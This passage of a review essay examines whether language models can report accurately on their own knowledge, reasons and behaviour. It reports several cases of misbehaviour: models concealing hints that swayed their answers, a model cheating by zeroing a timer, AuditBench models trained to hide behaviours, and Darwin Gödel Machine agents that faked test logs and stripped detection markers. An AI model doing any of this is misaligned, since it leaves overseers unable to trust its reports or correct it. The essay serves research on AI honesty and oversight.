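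Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with closely related models as well as unrelated ones. They used 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and gave them no extra training. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

For two sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", they measured a model's preference directly:

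preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

Researchers measured the probability a model gave to each of two sentences. They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If the model consults its own probabilities, its replies should fit them better than they fit the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity effect would predict. Even within one model, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, had the same result with text from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random words.

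This is a good criticism of comparisons that use only two very different models. It is weaker evidence that models can't predict themselves, because a model could answer "Which is better English?" well from what it has read about grammar, without considering what it would write. Song and colleagues also accept that larger commercial models might do better.

Naphade and colleagues later asked models without special training to predict their own outputs, such as a later word in an answer or their choice in a moral dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021). But like Binder's comparison, this one did not control for similarity.

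### Tests that do not ask for a report

A model can imitate how people talk about their confidence more easily than it can imitate good decisions that depend on confidence. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2026) adapted this idea from experiments on animals, which can't describe their mental states but can decline a difficult trial.

In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how well a simulated teammate does on 50 questions. For each new question, it chooses whether to answer or let the teammate answer, and tries to get the best score for the team. Ackerman already knew which questions the model got right on its own. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it would get wrong.

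The main difficulty is ruling out clues that an observer could also use, such as the length of a question. After Ackerman controlled for these statistically, the models' choices still correlated with how certain they had been, but only at about 0.3 to 0.5 at best, and the correlations varied between sets of questions. Newer and more capable models tended to do better. Some of the remaining correlation could come from unmeasured clues.

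The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it said before. Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different, so in a comparison condition Ackerman told the model only that its earlier response was lost. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the comparison and 40% in the game, its score is 25%, because the rate rose by 20 of a possible 80 percentage points.

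A model might also change its answers without knowing what they had been, by picking at random, choosing something implausible, or making its choices less predictable. Each strategy would produce a different pattern of answers. For instance, a model that chose implausible answers would rarely pick the option it had originally ranked second. But *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an earlier report on the games, found that four models picked that option in 44% to 73% of the cases where they changed their answer. In the later study, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did well on both sets of questions in a way that none of these strategies explained.

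### Tendencies across many situations

A bank would usually care more about how often its agent does something, such as hiding a loss, than about a single answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine sets of tests for behaviour such as lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. They measured how often each model did these things in different situations, then asked for predictions of that behaviour. A correlation of 1 between the predictions and the behaviour means that they rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that the predictions are no guide to the behaviour.

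| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

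The models therefore seem to have known something about AI agents in general but very little about themselves in particular. On some of the tests, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, so their lack of self-knowledge wasn't because they all behaved alike. The larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves.

The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was to lower its predictions of harmful behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar asked for predictions from a description alone, the predicted rates were 15 percentage points lower on average for questions about the model than for questions about AI agents in general. For example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user, whatever the subject. A bank might therefore get a more realistic estimate by asking about AI agents in general instead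 of "you".

These results can be consistent with Binder's. A model can work out a short answer while it processes a question about that answer, but, as Blandfort and Pawar point out, no single run of the network contains the rate of a behaviour across hundreds of situations. The results are harder to reconcile with the accurate self-reports of the model that Bozoukov and colleagues trained to gamble. However, that training may have affected nearly everything the model did, while most tendencies depend much more on the situation.

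### Explaining one's own computations

Predicting a choice doesn't require knowing the reason for it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could learn to report causes. They found the correct answers by experiment, then trained models to give them.

In one task, a multiple-choice question ended with a line such as "Hint: A", and the model had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. In another, the researchers took a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The model had to predict the effect, for example that the answer would change from France to Italy. The table shows how often explanations of Qwen3 8B were completely correct.

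| Model giving the explanation | Effect of a hint | Effect of replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, after training | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after the same training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, without training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Qwen explained itself much better than Llama explained it, but only after training. A third task suggests that this kind of advantage comes at least partly from similarity between models. Models had to describe what kinds of text produced a given pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76 out of 100 and Qwen scored 70, but the older Llama 3 8B scored 77. Li and colleagues concluded that a model explains another better when their activations are more alike. In this task the researchers also fed the pattern directly into the explaining model, so a very different model had to learn an unfamiliar format.

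In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied the causes of models' behaviour in more ordinary conversations. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, misread a piece of code and gave the wrong range for the numbers it produced, partly because the code used the names "max" and "min". The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

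Researchers used many experiments that changed the prompt to train models to predict whether such a change would affect their own behaviour. The models improved, including on kinds of conversation that were not in the training data. But when Qwen3 8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

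Li and colleagues used almost the same two models as Karvonen, so the difference in results probably comes from the questions. In Li's hint task, the model only had to work out a single letter, which it could do by simulating itself. Karvonen's questions were often about long replies, which a model could hardly work out before answering yes or no. Binder's models also lost their advantage when the answers got longer.

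Untrained explanations can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and for their reasons. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different patient, both with and without reading its explanation. The measure was

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

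If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, which counts as a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had made the same judgement. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family, so the other model's explanation still provided most of the gain. They see this drop as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. But a model that gives a lot of weight to chest pain may mention it both when it makes a diagnosis and when it explains one, without examining how it decided.

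About 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women. It may not have known that the victims' sex mattered to its choice, or it may have known and given a more acceptable reason.

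### Not knowing and not saying

A model that misreports reasons it has access to needs better incentives, but if it lacks that access, people need to give it better access or find the reasons some other way.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives an example of a model's apparent ignorance of its own method. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two processes at once. One estimated the total, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

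The researchers knew the model's description was wrong because they had traced the computation. They could not prove that the model was unable to describe its real method, but there was no obvious reason for it to hide that method. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it probably gave the explanation that people usually give.

Planting a hint is a simpler way to find one real cause of a model's answer. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. Turpin, Michael and colleagues established the method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and found that hints could change models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

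Later work tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the largest earlier study (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used a subtler hint, a black square beside the suggested option. Three reasoning models mentioned the square between 17% and 35% of the time, compared with 3% for the best non-reasoning model.

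Young gave six kinds of hint to 12 open reasoning models, and the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Comparing exact rates between studies is risky, because three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

By a count of keywords, the models Young tested acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their answers to the user. Ignorance can't explain why a model leaves the hint out of its answer when it has just written about it. Young thinks the models suppress it, but final answers are usually shorter than the reasoning and may leave out many other things too.

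Cases where the reasoning doesn't mention the hint either are harder to interpret. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A model might, for instance, check the suggested option first and then find a sound argument for it. A model can also read a hint without knowing that it changed the answer, since the model never sees what it would have answered without the hint. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the hint changed about half of Qwen's answers, but Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time before training.

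Other results look more like misreporting. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This gap is hard to explain if the model can't detect what influences it, though harmful hints may be easier to notice.

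*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted reasons directly in models' private reasoning. One planted passage told the model to leave Einstein out of its answer because pseudo-scientific groups had used his name, and a more extreme one gave hatred of humans as the reason. The passages influenced the answers, but the models did not disclose them. Because the models had the reason in their context as they wrote, this test is better than an ordinary hint at distinguishing ignorance from misreporting.

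### Training models to confess

Agents can misreport their actions as well as their reasons. In October 2026, ABC News reported that an OpenAI agent had falsely denied taking an action.

If a model knows more than it says, its reports about itself should become more accurate when honesty carries no penalty. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, they asked it for a separate confession about whether it had followed its instructions. Another model judged the confession only on its honesty, and nothing the model confessed could lower its reward for the original answer. In one test, the model had to write code that met an impossible speed limit. It cheated by setting the timer to zero and admitted this in its confession.

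Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI reported that the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Because that is a share of all cases, the share of violations it confessed to depends on how often it misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have confessed to 78% of its violations. Training improved the honesty of the confessions only modestly, so the model must already have been able to admit many of its violations.

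These confessions show that a model can deceive a user in its answer and still describe the deception accurately when asked in another way. They don't show that the model knows itself better than an observer does, because anyone who reads the code can see that the timer is set to zero.

The method is also less suited to cases where the model doesn't know the truth about itself. OpenAI attributed many of the missed confessions to confusion rather than concealment, and a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't recognised. The judge also has to know what an honest confession would contain. It can check a timer, but it could not tell from a transcript that Claude had added 36 and 59 without carrying the 1. If the judge rewarded the most plausible-sounding explanation, it would teach the model to keep describing the schoolbook method.

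## What happens to self-reports when the system changes

A model that describes itself accurately today may be wrong about itself after its next round of training. Training can change a state, such as a preference for risk, the model's report of that state, or both.

| Training changes | Example | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| State and report | Models that learn to gamble start calling themselves risk-seeking | They may have learned the description separately |
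| State only | A model acts on new preferences long before it can describe them | More training may close the gap |
| Report only | Models deny having preferences | Nobody tested the same models before the training |
| Neither | Learning to gamble hardly affects how a model describes its code | Nobody checked the code itself |

If a model's reports about itself were accurate before further training, they stay accurate when the training changes neither the reports nor the internal states they describe, or changes both in the same way. If the training changes only one, the reports become wrong, and a user may not be able to tell from the conversation.

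### Reports that change along with behaviour

Much of this research builds on *Tell Me About Yourself* by Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), which introduced the gambling experiment that Wang and colleagues and Bozoukov and colleagues later adapted. The models described themselves as risk-seeking, even though the training examples never labelled a gamble as risky and the conversation contained none of the models' own choices. According to Macar and colleagues, a model that had learned to write insecure code could also state, "The code I write is insecure."

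A model's self-reports can also change back when its old behaviour is restored. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training. These models rated themselves as more harmful, and their ratings moved back after further training corrected their behaviour. The effect was strong in models made harmful by training on trivia, but weaker and less consistent in those trained on code.

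Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models for much finer detail than "I like risks". They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, each of whom was shopping for one kind of thing. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. Each character had a random weight w between −100 and 100 for every attribute, and preferred the option with the higher score:

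score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

where each a is the amount of an attribute on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and the other attributes are equal. A condo with a height of 0.5 and an area of 0 scores 40. One with 0.75 for both scores 60 − 30, or 30, so Macbeth takes the smaller condo. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. Common sense couldn't help them guess, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

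The researchers worked out the models' actual weights from new choices the models made. In separate conversations, where the models could not see those choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported and actual weights.

| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
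| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the models practised on half the characters and the researchers tested them on the other half. The practice also helped the models describe preferences from their original training. For new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. Even so, a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the real weights. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

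Singh and colleagues point out that the training might have updated a stored description of the preferences, which the models then retrieved. They don't claim that the models looked inward. The distinction would matter little to someone who only wants a correct answer today. It could matter the next time the preferences change, because a separately stored description might not change with them.

A model's choices and its descriptions of them would be more likely to change together if they had the same cause. Wang and colleagues trained a single vector on risky or safe choices alone, and adding it to a model's activations produced self-descriptions at least as accurate as those produced by ordinary training. Bozoukov and colleagues extended this to insecure code, and with one such vector the model described its code correctly in 87% of answers, compared with 85% after ordinary training. These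 scores cover only the descriptions, so it is somewhat uncertain how fully the vector reproduced the insecure coding itself.

The vectors also seem specific to one subject. When Bozoukov and colleagues tested vectors for risk-taking on the questions about code, only about 20% of answers described the code as insecure. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the case where neither the state nor the report changes.

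### Behaviour that a model does not report

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the character experiment on open Qwen models and tested copies saved at different points in training. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, made good choices much earlier in training than it gave good reports.

| Saved copy | Correlation of choices with intended preferences | Correlation of reports with choices |
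|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After three times as much training | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The reports improved even though the training never included any. The early copy was already acting on preferences that it described poorly. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to describe their choices. In two of them, the reports tended to be the opposite of the choices.

The delay seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. In the later copy, the preferences were stored five or six layers nearer the input. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that put preferences into words can use them only if they are available early enough. To test this, they took a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported its preferences badly and trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40. Its reports were then much better than when the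 later layers could change too.

Researchers compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that did not. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to its choices and to its reports. Identical patterns of contributions would have a similarity of 1. The average was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. Researchers could use this method to look for a shared cause of choices and reports without reading the reports, but the two groups' scores overlap too much to settle the question for a single model.

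AuditBench is a collection of 56 test models, each given a worrying behaviour and then trained not to confess to it. One model gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise while treating other people normally. Another cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Neither admitted its behaviour when asked directly.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to both models. They had trained the adapter on other models to describe behaviours that those models had learned. With it attached, the two models described their own hidden behaviour in 22% and 26% of answers. In a smaller model, even adding one fixed vector made such descriptions more than twice as common. The vector was the same for every behaviour, so the information about each behaviour must already have been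 in the model.

The adapter also reports behaviours that the model doesn't have, often ones from the adapter's own training examples. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the adapter missed some of the seven behaviours they had implanted and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own adapter detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports.

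It may be better to question a separate model than the changed model itself. *LoRAcles* describes a model that reads the changes to another model's weights and answers questions about them, with state-of-the-art results on AuditBench. This requires access to the weight changes, but a changed model that has learned to conceal something can't block the method by refusing to answer.

### Trained denial

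Developers can also train a model's reports directly. DeTure (2026) argues in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* that companies have taught many models to deny having preferences or experiences, whatever is going on inside them. The evidence comes from 4,595 conversations with 115 models. DeTure asked each model which creative writing prompt it would choose "purely for your own enjoyment", had it respond to that prompt, and then asked it to describe and rate the quality of its thinking. Another AI model identified the denials.

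Most models seldom denied having preferences or experiences. Denials appeared in 11.4% of answers to the opening question and 18.0% of the final reflections, and 84 of the 115 models stayed at or below 25% on both. But the Qwen 3.5 family made denials 82% to 95% of the time at both points, and Kimi-K2.5 went from 2.5% in its opening answers to 100% in its final reflections. Models from the same company often behaved alike, so training is a plausible cause of these differences.

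DeTure thinks the denials are shallow because models that denied having preferences still proposed prompts about thresholds, erased memories and "the pause between heartbeats". This seems like weak evidence of an inner life, since people write about these subjects too, and asking for a creative prompt makes them more likely to come up. Choosing a subject on request also doesn't show a lasting preference.

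A more basic problem is that DeTure did not compare any model before and after the supposed training, so the study can't show that training changed the reports but not the states. Some of the denials may simply be true. The final questions came with a summary of research on introspection, which could have encouraged models to claim experiences. DeTure acknowledges labeling "the question is genuinely uncertain" the same way as a flat denial. DeTure also wrote the paper with Claude, which belongs to one of the model families in the study.

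AuditBench is a better example of training aimed only at reports, because its makers gave the models a known behaviour and then trained them not to admit it. To test denial in a similar way, researchers could measure a model's choices, train it to say it has no preferences, and measure the choices again. DeTure's larger worry is that a model which learns to misdescribe itself on one subject will become less honest about others. The study didn't test this, but an experiment could compare the model's honesty on other subjects before and after such training.

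### Changing behaviour by training reports

Training a model to talk differently about what it is doing can change what it does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method called counterfactual reflection training, which builds on the idea that a model reasons with concepts it is ready to put into words. If so, changing what a model would say when interrupted might also change how it behaves without interruption.

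Gurnee and colleagues tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. Start the model on one of ten thousand tasks and stop it partway through.
2. Add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Show the model twenty principles from the document that sets out Anthropic's aims for Claude, and have it write an answer that applies them to the task.
4. Remove the principles, and train the model to give that answer from the task and question alone.

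The training included no examples of better conduct on the tasks themselves. The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a bug, planted one in the code and claimed to have discovered it. In another, the model's instructions contained a hidden directive to mislead users, for example by exaggerating their legal risks to win more business. Scores ranged from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for full deception.

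| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with ethical concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden directive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After the training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more prominent in the J-space, the patterns for concepts the model is ready to express. Suppressing these patterns removed most of the gain on the first test. On the second test, suppressing them also made the original model more deceptive, raising its score from 0.38 to 0.48, so the patterns explain less of the improvement on that test.

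This is good evidence that training a model on one kind of statement can affect another kind, and that the concepts involved help cause the change. It is weaker evidence about actions, because both tests scored the model's statements to people, and in the first test the bug was already in the code. A model might become more likely to report inventing bugs without becoming less likely to invent them.

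The experiment also complicates training better self-reports. Teaching an agent to describe its attitude to risk may change how it bets, so researchers will need to check the description against its new behaviour.

### Training reports and behaviour to agree

MIT CSAIL's proposal for introspective interpretability would use this link in both directions, training models to give explanations that match their behaviour and to behave in line with their explanations. For example, a medical model that tends to agree with whatever diagnosis the user suggests should learn to report that tendency. If developers instead train it to report that it relies only on relevant symptoms, they would want the user's suggestion to influence it less.

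Requiring a model to match its own explanations is meant to make it rely on processes that people can understand. Users could then ask about its decisions and correct them in ordinary conversation. One difficulty the proposal lists is that the correct explanations keep changing, because training a model to explain itself can alter the behaviour it is explaining. Another is that many explanations are too easy to guess. When a model completes "Paris is the capital of", for example, anyone can see that "Paris" matters more than "the", so the model could say so correctly without any self-knowledge.

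Training a model so that its self-reports match its behavior can succeed without improving its understanding of itself. For example, an agent might take 70% of the gambles it meets but say that it takes 50%, the average for all agents. If it takes 52% after training and still says 50%, its error has fallen from 20 percentage points to 2 only because its behavior has moved closer to the average.

Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behaviour. On a test of discrimination, the models' self-reports improved, but so did predictions based only on the average behaviour of other models, because the training had made the models more alike. Only the self-reports' improvement beyond that of these predictions could be a sign of better self-knowledge.

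A model's reports about itself are still useful if they match its behaviour, even if the model doesn't understand itself. A bank would prefer an agent that calls itself cautious and acts cautiously, whatever the reason. But if reports and behaviour match only because of training, they may stop matching in a new situation or after another update. Atkinson and colleagues raise the possibility of a "correct confabulator", a model that gives accurate reports through a process unrelated to the behaviour it describes. One way to find such models would be to change the behaviour again, with no further training on reports, and see whether the reports change too.

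### Agents that keep false records

A system that rewrites itself also needs accurate reports of what it has done. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents edit their own scaffolds, one agent wrote a false log showing that its code had passed tests the agent had never run. Because the log was then in its context, the agent went on as though its changes had worked.

The model may have done this without trying to deceive anyone. To a language model, a tool's output is more text, and in records of programming work a successful test often follows a change to the code, so a model continuing such a record can write the test result itself. The effect on later decisions is still the same as if the model had lied.

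The builders then asked the system to reduce these fabrications, and scored its agents with a program that looked for special markers in their records of tool use. Some agents made real improvements. In other cases, the system removed the markers despite instructions to leave them alone, so the program could no longer detect false records and reported success.

In the system's main experiments, invented logs could not directly raise an agent's score, because the final tests ran outside the agent. Ordinary software can check whether a test has run, so nobody has to rely on the agent's report. Software that checks whether an edit has changed an agent's goals is much harder to write.

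### What an agent would have to know before changing itself

An agent has to know its current goal to judge whether an edit to itself serves that goal, but the early copy in Atkinson's experiment could barely describe the preferences it was acting on. If it had judged an edit by its own description of those preferences, it might have rejected a change that suited its real ones.

The agent would also have to predict what the edit will do, which is harder than describing itself before or after a change. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who trained models to explain their own computations, but predicting how a permanent change to billions of weights will affect years of decisions is a far larger task.

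An edit can also damage a system's ability to report on itself. A footnote to the MIT proposal credits Anthropic researcher Sam Marks with pointing out that training may disrupt whatever allows a model to describe itself. If an agent says "I am as cautious as before" after an edit, it may still be as cautious, or its reports may no longer reflect its caution. Keeping the old version would help people distinguish these possibilities, because they could give both versions the same choices and compare what each does with what it says.

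Imperfect reports can still reduce the risk of accepting a harmful edit. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 edits make it more reckless, and that its reports reveal 6 of these without any false alarms. Of the 94 edits that seem safe, 4 are harmful, so the risk falls from 10% to about 4%. Behavioural tests might catch some of the remaining four, unless the same edits make both the reports and the tests inaccurate. That could easily happen if the agent selects its edits by whether they pass these checks, because it would keep the harmful edits that neither check detects.

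How much a self-modifying agent needs to know about itself depends on how much people can check. If its owners can test each version and restore an earlier one, it can manage with little self-knowledge, as today's coding agents do. An agent that approved its own edits with nobody to correct it would need reports that stay accurate through every change. It would also need a way to tell, without relying on those reports, when they had stopped being accurate.
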